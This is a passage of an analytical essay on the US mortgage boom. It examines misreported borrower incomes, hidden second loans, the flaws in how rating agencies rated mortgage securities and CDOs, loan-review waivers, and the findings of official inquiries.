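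Misreported incomes matter for a dispute over what drove the boom. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi argued in 2009 that looser credit had gone disproportionately to low-income areas. Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino replied that lenders had made more loans in those areas, but that the average loan there had not grown faster than elsewhere. Mian and Sufi answered that the reported incomes were inflated and that their critics had mishandled second loans. Inflated incomes could hide looser lending. For example, a borrower who earns $50,000, claims $65,000 and borrows $195,000 appears to owe three times her income but really owes 3.9 times.

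Foote and colleagues tested this by replacing reported incomes with the median income of the neighborhood, taken from census data. They also used a separate government housing survey, where exaggerating income could not help people get a loan, and combined second loans with first ones. On these figures, average loan sizes still rose in about the same proportion at all income levels during the 2000s. They conclude that misreporting occurred but was too small to support Mian and Sufi's argument, and that both lenders and borrowers expected house prices to keep rising.

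This addresses who borrowed more, but doesn't establish how often individual applicants lied. If lying were equally common at every income level, the pattern they studied would barely change. A neighborhood's median income also can't identify a particular false entry, and it is a poor guide to a buyer's income where newcomers earn more than existing residents.

### Second loans and absent owners

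Two other entries were easy to get wrong. The first was how much the borrower owed on the house. Many buyers in the mid-2000s took out a second mortgage at the time of purchase to cover part of the down payment. Suppose a buyer pays $400,000 for a house with a first loan of $320,000 and a second of $60,000. The record of the first loan shows debt at 80% of the price, but she actually owes 95%. If the price then falls by 10%, the record implies that she still has $40,000 in equity, when in fact she owes $20,000 more than the house is worth and can no longer pay off both loans by selling it.

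Krainer and Laderman suspected that some borrowers in their California data had second loans that the data didn't show. Many first mortgages there were for exactly 80% of the house's value, and these borrowers were more likely to default than their other characteristics implied, as we would expect if some had a second loan. But the same lender may have made both loans and known the full debt, while the database recorded them separately, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone hid a second loan. Public mortgage records didn't distinguish first from second loans until 2004, and even then they didn't link the two. Foote and colleagues had to build an algorithm and use confidential application dates to pair them.

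The second entry was whether the buyer would live in the house. Lenders charged less to buyers who would, so investors had a reason to say they would too. In the records that Foote and colleagues used, the share of purchase loans to buyers who said they would live in the house fell by almost ten percentage points during the boom. Because borrowers reported this themselves, the true fall could have been larger. Jiang and colleagues found that loans on homes the owner didn't occupy were more likely to become delinquent and that loan buyers avoided them, so a false answer also made a loan easier to sell.

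Loan buyers could have been more suspicious. Jiang and colleagues report that investors sought out low-documentation loans, which paid higher interest rates even though the borrowers looked as good on paper as those who had proved their income. These loans were a bargain only if few of the borrowers were lying, and Jiang and colleagues say this assumption proved wrong. The loans did not perform much worse than fully documented ones until 2007, so investors who relied on defaults as a warning learned too late. Bank officers also told the researchers that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never asked whether a loan had come through a broker, and private investors didn't ask until 2006, although brokered loans turned out to be riskier.

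### A sound model with false inputs

A modest number of false entries can raise losses a lot even when the software's model is sound. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 4% of borrowers who owe 80% of the house's value will default, and 12% of those who owe 95%. If one in five loans recorded at 80% is really at 95%, then 5.6% of the loans recorded at 80% will default, which is 40% more than the lender expected.

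A model refitted on these loans would predict a 5.6% default rate for loans recorded at 80%, but that prediction is correct only while one in five borrowers has a hidden second loan. If the proportion rises to half, the default rate rises to 8%, and refitting can't account for the increase until the new loans fail. Borrowers who really owe 80% also pay for the others' higher risk.

Overstated incomes could do harm even though the debt-to-income ratio predicted default only weakly in Freddie Mac's data. Lenders often still enforced a maximum ratio, so an inflated income could turn a refusal into an approval or allow a larger loan. If a borrower's debt payments take 50% of her true income, overstating that income by 30% lowers the reported ratio to about 38%. The modelers also estimated the weak relationship mostly from borrowers whose income someone had checked, and people who report spending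 half their income on debt may be quite different from those who have to invent income to qualify.

The credit score was harder to falsify than income, occupancy or total debt. The bank that Jiang and colleagues studied collected scores from all three credit bureaus and used the middle one, so a borrower could not easily steer the result to an exact target such as 620. A lender could rely on that score without asking the borrower anything. The other facts were only as reliable as the checks someone had made on them, and a lender that stopped checking would not have seen any change in its software's predictions.

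## Studies of mortgage ratings and of the investors who relied on them

Rating agencies used the same recorded figures as underwriting software, so a false income or a hidden second loan distorted their estimates too. Rating an AAA tranche was also harder than predicting whether one borrower would default, because the agency had to estimate the chance that losses on thousands of loans would together exceed the cushion below the tranche. That chance depends on how likely the borrowers are to default at the same time.

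### How an agency sized the cushion

*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the commissioners had not approved, reconstructs Moody's method for subprime pools from the company's public documents. From about 1996 until late 2006, an analyst first estimated a pool's average lifetime loss from characteristics such as credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. In one of Moody's sample pools, raising the average loan-to-value ratio by ten points increased this estimate from 2.96% to 4.76%. The analyst then adjusted the estimate according to Moody's opinion of the originator and chose a standard deviation, which was smaller for large pools spread over many states. These two figures defined a lognormal curve of possible losses, in which most outcomes lie fairly near the average but a few are several times larger.

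The curve determines how big a cushion each tranche needs. A hypothetical pool with an average loss of 4% and a standard deviation of 2% might have a 2% chance of losing more than 9.4% and a 0.1% chance of losing more than 15.4%. An agency that allowed AAA bonds a 0.1% chance of default would require a 15.4% cushion and could rate the other 84.6% of the pool AAA. If riskier loans then raised the average loss to 6% and the standard deviation to 3%, the same standard would require a 23.1% cushion. An agency that kept the cushion at 15.4% would be giving an AAA rating to a bond with about a 1.3% chance of default.

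Standard & Poor's and Fitch designed their ratings to measure the chance of default, while Moody's designed its ratings to measure the expected loss. Moody's benchmark for a bond rated Aaa (its name for AAA) was an average loss of less than $16 over five years on each $1 million. Investors and regulators mostly treated the agencies' ratings as equivalent.

In 2003 Moody's introduced a model that tested each loan under 1,250 scenarios for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across these scenarios. Moody's used the model at first for large prime loans and for Alt-A loans, which fall between prime and subprime and often have little documentation. It began using a version for subprime pools only in late 2006. Whichever model the analysts used, a committee then voted on the rating and could depart from the model's result.

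The agency rated a CDO from the ratings of the bonds in it, without going back to the mortgages. It converted each bond's rating into a chance of default and a recovery rate, and added an assumption about how closely the defaults were correlated. Any mistake in a bond's rating therefore carried over into the CDO's rating.

### Two bonds and two junior tranches

Imagine a pool of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A senior claim on the pool fails only if both bonds default, and a junior claim fails if either one does. If the bonds default independently, the senior claim's risk is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If they always default together, its risk is 10%, and pooling has achieved nothing. In general,

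P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults.

If two bonds each have a 10% chance of default and are independent, a junior claim that fails when either defaults has a 19% chance of failing (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). A CDO can buy the junior claims from two such pools and issue a new senior claim that fails only if both junior claims fail. If the two pools are independent, the new claim has a 3.6% chance of failing (19% × 19%), which makes it look safer than the original bonds. If the junior claims always fail together, its chance of failing is 19%.

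| Correlation | Risk of a senior claim on two bonds | Risk of a senior claim on two junior tranches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 19.0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between two bonds nearly doubles the risk of the senior claim on them. Junior tranches of mortgage pools should also be more closely correlated than single mortgages. One borrower may default because of an illness or a divorce, which doesn't affect other borrowers. Such misfortunes average out in a pool of thousands, so an unusually large loss usually means that house prices have fallen or jobs have disappeared, which also hurts other pools.

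The agencies based their correlations on historical data and assumptions, according to the Commission's staff. Much of the loan data came from the 1990s, when house prices didn't fall nationally, so it couldn't show how closely different pools would fail together.

CDOs were also very sensitive to the estimated chance of default. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives an example that traces back to *The Economics of Structured Finance*, by Coval, Jurek and Stafford. A pool holds 100 mortgages, each with an independent 5% chance of default. The tenth tranche from the bottom pays in full unless ten or more mortgages default, so it fails 2.82% of the time. A CDO then combines the tenth tranches from 100 such pools and is divided in the same way. Its tenth tranche fails only about 0.05% of the time.

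If the true chance of default on each mortgage is 6% instead of 5%, and mortgages still default independently, the first tenth tranche fails 7.75% of the time, nearly three times as often as expected. The second tenth tranche fails almost 25% of the time, about 450 times as often as expected. An error of one percentage point is easy to make, especially if a fifth of the borrowers at a given loan-to-value ratio have unrecorded second loans.

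### Cushions that did not grow with the risk

In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) tested whether the agencies kept their standards steady. They collected data on 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of all such deals. These deals contained about 60,000 securities and 12.1 million loans. On average, 82.4% of a subprime deal and 93.1% of an Alt-A deal received an AAA rating.

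To judge the ratings fairly, they needed a measure of risk that the agencies could have calculated at the time. For each half-year they fitted a default model to loan records ending three months earlier, then used it to predict defaults on the loans in the new deals. To limit the influence of hindsight, they kept the model simple and included only variables that the agencies also used. They then compared each deal's AAA cushion with its predicted default rate, allowing for other protections such as bond insurance and the interest margin.

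The average subprime cushion grew from 2001 to the end of 2004 and then stayed about the same until mid-2007, although the loans became much riskier after 2004. After adjusting for this added risk, Ashcraft and colleagues found that the AAA cushion fell by 13 percentage points on subprime deals and 3 points on Alt-A deals between early 2005 and mid-2007. They describe both falls as about half of the average cushion, but by their own averages the subprime fall is closer to three-quarters. Like the invented agency with its 15.4% cushion, the agencies had mostly left the cushion unchanged while the loans got worse.

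Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half of this decline, and riskier loans account for most of the rest. The agencies could see both. Ashcraft and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that deals got more generous ratings when they contained loans from places where house prices had recently risen fast. Prices in those places often had the furthest to fall, so the boom reduced investors' protection against losses where they would need it most.

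Ashcraft and colleagues also compared deals issued in the same quarter, which removes the effect that the later crash had on all deals. The ratings were informative, because deals with larger cushions generally had more defaults. But for almost every year's deals, the simple model predicted first-year defaults better than the cushions did. That is a poor result for agencies that had more data and could question the lenders, although the model was built to predict early defaults and the ratings were meant to cover losses over the life of a bond.

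Low-documentation deals did worse than their ratings implied, even compared with other risky deals. This was true of deals from every year from 2001 onward, including years when few borrowers defaulted, so the agencies could have noticed it well before the crisis. The pattern fits Moody's published example, which added little protection for missing paperwork, and Skreta and Veldkamp's theory about assets that are hard to evaluate. But the agencies may just have relied on old records of low-documentation borrowers, from before worse borrowers started using the same programs.

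The cause of the falling standards is also uncertain. Agencies may have reacted slowly, since the deals of 2003 to 2005 had few early defaults and would have made thin cushions look safe. Or the fees from a record number of deals may have outweighed the risk to their reputations, as in the model by Bolton and colleagues. The fee explanation fits the years after 2004 well, but it less easily explains why cushions grew between 2001 and 2004, when the market was already expanding quickly.

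### AAA slices larger than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used the output of a major rating agency's own model for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, not all of which contained mortgage securities. They ran a standard simulation on the same inputs to estimate the AAA share of each CDO. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, so the agency's model was not unusual. But the correlation between the model's AAA shares and the ones the agency finally approved was only 0.49.

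In 84% of the CDOs, the approved AAA tranche was larger than the model allowed. The average difference was 12.1% of the CDO. The gap was largest for CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency approved 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the approved share was 85.3%, almost exactly what the model gave. The adjustments therefore made AAA tranches similar in size even when the underlying assets differed.

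Griffin and Tang found that factors that might justify overruling the agency's model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by July 2009. Like the underwriters in Freddie Mac's contest, the people at the agency added nothing useful to the model's result, but their adjustments mostly favored the seller, whereas the underwriters' opinions were close to random.

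The banks that assembled and sold CDOs were well placed to press for this. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew the likely rating before they asked for one. If they couldn't agree with an agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

Griffin and Tang also found that the agency broke its own published standard for how often AAA bonds may default. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met it, and more than nine in ten met only the AA standard. From about April 1, 2007, new CDOs mostly met the AAA standard exactly. The looser standard added only 2.7% to the size of the AAA tranche, much less than the adjustments did. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have deserved a BBB rating on average, and the whole set would have been worth about $86 billion less. These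 figures come from a 2009 draft, but the *Journal of Finance* version (Griffin and Tang 2012) keeps the main result, that the adjustments produced increasingly large AAA tranches.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, come closer to identifying the motive by comparing two departments of the same agency, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored them afterwards. The departments had different financial incentives, and the one that rated new CDOs made more favorable assumptions. Neither changes in the CDOs' assets, the time between the two departments' reports, nor the collapse of the market explained the difference. If the rating department had followed the monitoring department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test. The agency later downgraded CDOs with more favorable assumptions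 more often.

The agency's monitoring staff evidently knew how to make more cautious assumptions, but the agency failed to use their work when it rated new deals.

Competition between agencies could push ratings up because sellers shop for the best one, or because an agency loosens its standards to match a rival's. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found some evidence of shopping. Tranches that only S&P had rated were more likely to be downgraded than those that Moody's or Fitch had rated. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping for a single rating can't explain most of the failures. Benmelech and Dlugosz put more blame on statistical models that left out the chance of a downturn hitting every borrower at once.

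Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found nearly the opposite for the AAA tranches of CDOs. Investors paid more for tranches with two ratings, yet these defaulted more often than tranches with one. A second rating should protect investors if a seller is hiding an unfavorable opinion, but much less so if both agencies have lowered their standards to keep the business.

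### What happened to the ratings

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007 and gave 90% of them, by value, its top rating, Aaa. It also rated $736 billion of CDOs, 84% of them Aaa. The Commission's staff followed the securities issued in 2006. In the table, Baa is Moody's equivalent of BBB, and a default means investors did not receive some of the principal due to them.

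| Securities from 2006 | Share that Moody's downgraded | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities first rated Aaa | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| Mortgage securities first rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDOs first rated Aaa | Over 90% | About 80% |
| CDOs first rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The shares are based on the number of securities, not their dollar value, so a bond that lost a little counts the same as one that lost everything. Moody's had downgraded about 80% of the Aaa mortgage securities by the middle of 2009, but most were still paying. An Aaa CDO was about eight times as likely to default as a mortgage security with the same rating from the same agency. We would expect this pattern if the agencies had made moderate errors in rating mortgage securities and then used those ratings as inputs to the CDO model.

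The downgrades were also much more severe than those on corporate bonds, according to a comparison by Benmelech and Dlugosz that the Commission's staff cite. When agencies revised corporate bond ratings during the wave of bankruptcies from 2000 to 2002, the average change was 1.8 notches downward. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA−. Moody's average downgrade of structured securities, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. About 64% of the downgrades in those two years involved securities tied to home loans.

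### The agencies' defense

Ashcraft and colleagues quote two executives who defended the agencies. Michael Kanef of Moody's told the Senate in 2007 that the company had raised its loss estimates and cushions on subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, and had warned investors about looser lending. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told a House committee in 2009 that S&P had used data going back to the Great Depression and expected some decline in housing markets, but that, like virtually everyone else, it had not expected one so steep.

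Kanef was right that cushions grew, but most of the growth came before 2005, and the risk of the loans then grew faster. Sharma's argument is stronger. By the first quarter of 2009, national house prices had fallen 31% from their peak. Ashcraft and colleagues cite work by Kristopher Gerardi and others in which models fitted to earlier loans account for the rise in defaults reasonably well when given the house prices that actually followed. Much of the error in the ratings therefore came from misjudging house prices.

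Some of Moody's own economists were more pessimistic. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating business, forecast that house prices would fall by 10% or more in nearly 20 metropolitan areas and would probably fall nationally in 2007. The predicted declines were far milder than the actual crash, so the forecast only partly undermines the defense, but it shows that predicting a national fall was respectable before the last of the boom's deals were sold.

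Moody's actions the following summer are harder to defend. On July 10, 2007, it downgraded 399 subprime tranches issued in 2006. It then rated another $119 billion of mortgage securities, 90% of them Aaa, and $51 billion of CDOs, 88% of them Aaa. By the middle of 2009, it had downgraded nearly all the mortgage securities from the second half of 2007 that it had first rated Aaa or Baa.

An unexpected crash can explain why ratings were too high across the board, but not why low-documentation deals did worse than their ratings in every year since 2001, or why one agency approved larger AAA tranches than its own model allowed. The agencies could have detected this pattern of errors from their own records. S&P pointed out in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had examined the agencies and found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang concede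 that, apart from a few embarrassing emails, direct evidence of misconduct was lacking at that time, and their own evidence can't show what any analyst intended.

### Prices and what investors knew

The economist Manuel Adelino tested whether buyers of mortgage securities relied only on ratings. If they did their own analysis, they should have demanded higher interest on bonds that later did badly than on other bonds with the same rating. For tranches below AAA, the interest rate at issue helped predict later trouble, so buyers of these riskier tranches seem to have used information beyond the rating. For AAA tranches, according to Ashcraft and colleagues, he found no connection between the initial price and later performance, and he concluded that their buyers had relied too much on ratings.

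AAA investors supplied more than four-fifths of the money for a typical subprime deal. Dang, Gorton and Holmström argue that the owner of very safe debt has little reason to investigate it, so it isn't surprising that these investors didn't. But AAA prices could also have failed to predict losses, as Adelino found, if investors had studied the loans carefully and still shared everyone else's view of house prices.

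He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, asked whether agencies favored the large issuers that brought them the most business, and found that at least some AAA investors were more suspicious. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, tranches from large issuers initially paid higher interest than similar tranches from small issuers, including among those rated AAA. Their prices also fell more later. Investors apparently demanded the extra interest because they trusted a large issuer's AAA rating less than a small issuer's.

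This is compatible with Adelino's result. An investor can learn to distrust a large issuer without examining any of its loans. Distinguishing a good deal from a bad one by the same issuer takes much more work, which AAA investors seem to have skipped. The extra interest may well have been too little, since the prices of large issuers' securities fell further.

Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011), in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, compared how much ratings influenced prices with how well they predicted defaults. Among deals with similar loans and structures, those with better ratings sold at higher prices, but these differences in ratings were much less useful for predicting defaults than for explaining prices. On this preliminary evidence, investors paid for differences in ratings that often had little to do with default risk, many of which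 they would have ignored had they checked the loans.

Even an accurate rating can mislead an investor who relies on it alone. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) point out that ratings measure how much a bond is likely to lose but not when. Suppose two bonds each pay $100 and have a 1% chance of paying nothing. The first can fail at any time, for reasons unrelated to the economy. The second fails only in a severe slump, which has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss on both is $1, so they would get the same rating. But people need money more in a slump, when they may have lost their jobs and their other investments. If investors value a dollar in a slump at three times an average dollar, the first bond is worth about $99 and the second about $97, leaving interest aside.

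Pooling mortgages removes the losses from individual bad luck but leaves those from a general slump, so a senior tranche loses money mainly in a slump. Coval and colleagues found that many structured securities paid investors far less than other investments with similar risks. On this account, investors could have overpaid even if every agency had been honest and estimated the chance of default correctly.

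Some traders reacted before the agencies. The ABX indices tracked the cost of insuring subprime securities, with a separate index for each rating. Each index started at 100 and fell as insurance became more expensive. By February 27, 2007, the index for BBB tranches issued in the second half of 2006 had fallen to about 67, but Moody's downgraded few 2006 securities with that rating until October. The AAA index dropped noticeably in August and November of 2007, but Moody's downgraded almost no AAA mortgage securities until the middle of 2008. Some traders had therefore analyzed the securities by early 2007, but unlike a pension fund that only bought bonds, they could profit by betting against them.

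### Trust in ratings and rules that rewarded them

Many investors trusted ratings and also had to follow rules based on them. A 2001 US rule set the capital that banks had to hold against mortgage securities according to their ratings, requiring five times as much for a BBB security as for one rated AAA or AA. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave the example of a CDO built mainly from BBB tranches, with an AAA tranche making up 76% of its value. A bank that sold its BBB tranches and bought the same amount of that AAA tranche would cut the capital required for this investment by 80%, although both investments depend on the same kind of mortgages.

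Similar rules required money market funds to hold securities with one of the two highest short-term ratings, or unrated securities of comparable quality. From 1989, a relaxed federal rule let pension funds buy mortgage securities rated A or higher. Private contracts also used ratings, and a downgrade could force a company to hand over collateral or repay its debts early.

Economists have separated the two motives for other kinds of bonds. Doron Kliger and Oded Sarig studied what happened when Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones, so that a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3. The issuers' finances had not changed, but bond prices moved according to the new grades, so investors must have found them informative. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan studied what happened when the Securities and Exchange Commission recognized a smaller agency, DBRS, whose existing ratings then began to count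 under federal rules. Those ratings contained no new information, but the prices of the bonds DBRS had already rated moved in the direction its ratings implied. Ashcraft and colleagues, who summarize both studies, take them as evidence that ratings affect what borrowers pay.

Neither study measures how much of the demand for AAA mortgage securities came from trust in the ratings and how much came from rules based on them. The two motives are difficult to separate because the same investors often had both. Motives also differed among buyers. A pension fund, unlike a bank, gained nothing from lower capital requirements but might have had no practical alternative to trusting the rating agency.

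Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, acknowledged that investors generally could not get data on the individual loans and that many could not follow the statistical methods. Small funds therefore relied on ratings partly because they lacked the skill to do the analysis themselves and partly to avoid duplicating the agencies' work, which was sensible as long as the agencies did the checking properly.

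The insurer AIG used its own models to decide how much risk to accept when it insured the safest tranches of CDOs, but it still depended on the ratings. Its contracts required it to hand over collateral if the agencies downgraded the securities, and the resulting demands for cash helped push it into a government rescue.

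## What official inquiries and a court found inside the firms

Loan records and ratings data can show that checks weakened, but they rarely show what the people involved knew. After the crash, congressional inquiries demanded internal documents and questioned witnesses, and investors sued. The resulting evidence helps explain how a check failed and who knew, but it is a poor guide to how often checks failed, because investigators look for the worst documents and publish those.

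### A memo on getting past Zippy

Zippy was JPMorgan Chase's in-house automated underwriting system. In March 2008 The Oregonian obtained a memo with a Chase logo, titled "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", on how to get risky loans through it. According to Calculated Risk (2008), in *Zippy Cheats & Tricks*, the memo concerned stated-income loans, for which borrowers didn't have to prove what they earned. One of its three steps was to lump salary, commissions, bonuses and tips together, which can make an income look steadier than it is because a lender may count irregular pay for less than a salary. An Oregonian editorial, quoted in CBS News' *Zippy*, says the memo also advised leaving out gifts of money and overstating income and assets.

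Software that gives quick decisions makes it easier to inflate a borrower's income. Suppose a borrower earns $4,800 a month and has debt payments of $2,500, a debt-to-income ratio of 52%, and the lender's software refuses anyone above 50%. A broker who can resubmit the application only has to raise the stated income to $5,000 for the software to stop refusing her. A human underwriter who saw the same file come back with a higher income might ask why.

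A Chase spokesman confirmed that the email came from the bank but denied that the memo was company policy. Chase fired the account representative in Portland who had sent it. HousingWire's *It's always the weakest link* reported that she said she hadn't written it and that someone else had sent it to her. The Oregonian couldn't establish how widely it had circulated. Calculated Risk's *More On Chase and the Zippy Tricks* (2008) described the memo as undoubtedly unofficial and pointed out that the tricks might have changed only a loan's price or paperwork, not whether it was approved.

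The memo is good evidence that some people who used the software knew it would accept whatever they typed. It doesn't show how many loans were approved this way. The comparisons of mortgage records with Census incomes are a better guide to that, though they can't distinguish lies about income from changes in paperwork.

### What Clayton's clients did with failed loans

Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of loans for securitizers, reviewed more than 911,000 loans between the first quarter of 2006 and the second quarter of 2007, according to Inquiry Commission evidence reported in HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says*. About 54% met the guidelines, and Clayton rejected 28%. Its clients waived 39% of those rejections, which is about 11% of all the loans it reviewed, or roughly 100,000.

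HousingWire overstated the result when it described all the loans that missed the guidelines, 46% of the total, as "bad loans". Clayton didn't reject 18% of the total even though they missed the guidelines, presumably because it thought these loans had enough strengths to make up for breaking a rule. Even a rejection didn't mean that Clayton expected a default. Beal told the Commission that a breach could be as serious as an appraisal that didn't support the value of the house, or as minor as a credit score of 640 where the lender required 650. A pass meant only that the loan followed the seller's own guidelines, which might allow borrowers to state an income without proving it.

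The small samples probably let through more weak loans than the waivers did, although the waivers received most of the attention. Suppose a client picks 100 loans at random from a pool of 1,000, and the results match Clayton's averages. Clayton rejects 28, and the client waives 11 of these and sends back 17. About 252 of the 900 unreviewed loans would also have failed. The client then has 983 loans, of which 263, or 27%, either failed the review or would have. If the client had waived nothing, the share would still have been 26%. Only a much larger sample would have reduced it substantially, and Beal says that clients asked for one only occasionally.

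This calculation assumes random samples. Clients sometimes chose the loans that worried them most, and Clayton generally didn't know when they had. In those cases, both the unreviewed loans and the finished pool would have been better than the sample.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that loan purchasers and securitizers "ignored their own due diligence", although they used it to bargain with sellers for lower prices and better promises in the sale contract. When buyers can see that a lender was careless, as Clayton's clients could, and pay less for its loans, the lender bears the cost. But as far as Beal knew, investors never saw the reports and the prospectuses never mentioned Clayton's work. A securitizer could therefore use the failures Clayton found to buy a pool at a discount, then sell the securities at the usual price and leave investors with the loans. On a pool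 the size of New Century's, a 1% discount would have been worth $8.8 million.

Clayton's records are strong evidence of what its clients knew. From late 2005, its system gave a separate code to loans that Clayton had failed and the client had waived, so a client's staff could list the failed loans they had accepted. The records don't show how those loans performed later, and Clayton generally didn't know which ones the client later bought.

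Accounts of what the rating agencies knew are less certain. Keith Johnson became Clayton's president in May 2006, after about nine months as acting president of Long Beach Mortgage, a subprime lender. He testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the three big agencies had rejected evidence that many loans were substandard. Naked Capitalism's *Rating Agencies, the Subprime Blame Game and Fishy FCIC Testimony* (2010) was skeptical and questioned why he hadn't come forward earlier. It noted that investors have about three years to sue over a securities sale and that the subprime market was finished by May 2007, so Johnson's account came too late to help them by September 2010.

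That is a reason to question Johnson's motives, but it doesn't contradict him. Beal's testimony is consistent with Johnson's if Clayton offered the agencies its findings and they declined. Clayton may have been able to offer only general results, though, because the detailed reports belonged to its clients. The firm complained in October 2010 that industry analysts had misinterpreted its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence* (2010).

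### Short staffing and market share at the rating agencies

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) was the first official account of the rating agencies' internal work. SEC examiners found that the agencies had struggled to keep up with the growth in deals from 2002. The agencies' own staffing rose with the volume of mortgage securities, but at two agencies it did not keep pace with CDOs, which were also becoming more complex. Internal documents showed that two agencies had issued some ratings before resolving problems found during the analysis, according to the Risk.net article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*.

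If the number of deals triples while the staff grows by half, each deal gets half as much attention. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said that firms without enough staff "often cut corners", as Langton (2008) reported in *SEC finds shortcomings in credit rating agencies' disclosure to investors*. The SEC found shortcomings at every agency it examined, and all of them agreed to reforms. S&P said the examination found no evidence that it had lowered its standards to please issuers. Both can be true, because an agency can leave its written standards alone and still give its analysts too little time to apply them.

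In its 635-page report of April 2011, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the inaccurate ratings at Moody's and S&P on the pursuit of market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and too few staff to rate new securities and monitor old ones. The two-year bipartisan inquiry used the firms' emails and memos, according to the subcommittee's *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The agencies threatened to fire analysts who lost lucrative business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*.

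The threat of losing their jobs over a lost client could explain why the department that rated new CDOs made more favorable assumptions than the one that monitored them, as Griffin and Tang found at one agency. It also suggests that the analysts' skill was not the only problem, because an analyst who recognizes a weak deal has little reason to object if she could be fired for losing the client.

Outdated models were a separate weakness. Moody's had already rated most of the boom's subprime deals by the time it began using its newer scenario model for subprime pools. An agency might delay a new model because it takes time to build and test, or because it would require bigger cushions against losses and drive away business. Outsiders cannot tell from the delay alone which reason applies.

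The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also put some of the blame on the law. According to its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), rules requiring banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets put pressure on the agencies to supply high ratings. This fits the models in which a rating has value even if nobody believes it.

The politicians who produced the report had taken a position before they finished it. A year earlier, at the hearing on the agencies, the subcommittee's chairman had compared lenders to polluters (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010). The documents are still genuine, and they are good evidence that commercial pressure existed and that staff felt it, but they can't show how many ratings it changed. The measured gap between the AAA tranches that an agency's model allowed and the ones the agency approved is better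 evidence of the size of the problem, though it doesn't show why the agency approved them.

### The Commission's dissents

The Inquiry Commission split over whether these failures caused the crisis. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reported that six Democratic members endorsed the final report, three Republicans wrote a joint dissent, and a fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own. The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction".

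Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, who dissented jointly, agreed with parts of the majority's account. They listed ten causes they considered essential, including failures in credit rating and securitization. They objected that the majority had described many failures without separating the essential ones from the rest. They also pointed out that other countries had housing bubbles, which the misconduct of American lenders can't explain. Their dissent treats each cause briefly, partly because the six-member majority had limited its length.

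This is a fair objection to much of the documentary evidence. A memo or a waiver can prove that someone behaved badly, but house prices might have risen and fallen almost as far if that person had behaved well. Nine of the ten commissioners still thought bad ratings mattered.

Wallison put much more weight on government housing policy. He told the House Financial Services Committee that the Commission had not investigated several possible causes thoroughly enough to support its conclusions. He argued that it had asked what management mistakes made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fail, when it should have asked how much the two companies had contributed to the unprecedented number of weak loans. A partisan report by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011) stressed that the other Republican commissioners had also rejected his position.

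The loan records give Wallison's argument limited support as an explanation for weaker screening, because the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought did no worse than the ones lenders kept. Housing policy could still have raised demand for houses, and therefore prices, without making anyone screen loans less carefully. Wallison's complaint about the investigation is separate from his theory. If the Commission searched less hard for documents about housing policy than for documents about banks, it would have found fewer of them whether or not his theory was right.

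### How one product got its AAA rating

A court can examine whether a particular mistake changed a particular result without explaining a whole crisis. In November 2012 the Australian judge Jayne Jagot did this for notes that S&P had rated AAA in 2006 and that 13 councils in New South Wales had bought. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Jagot, 2012), she found S&P liable, along with the bank that designed the notes and the firm that sold them to the councils.

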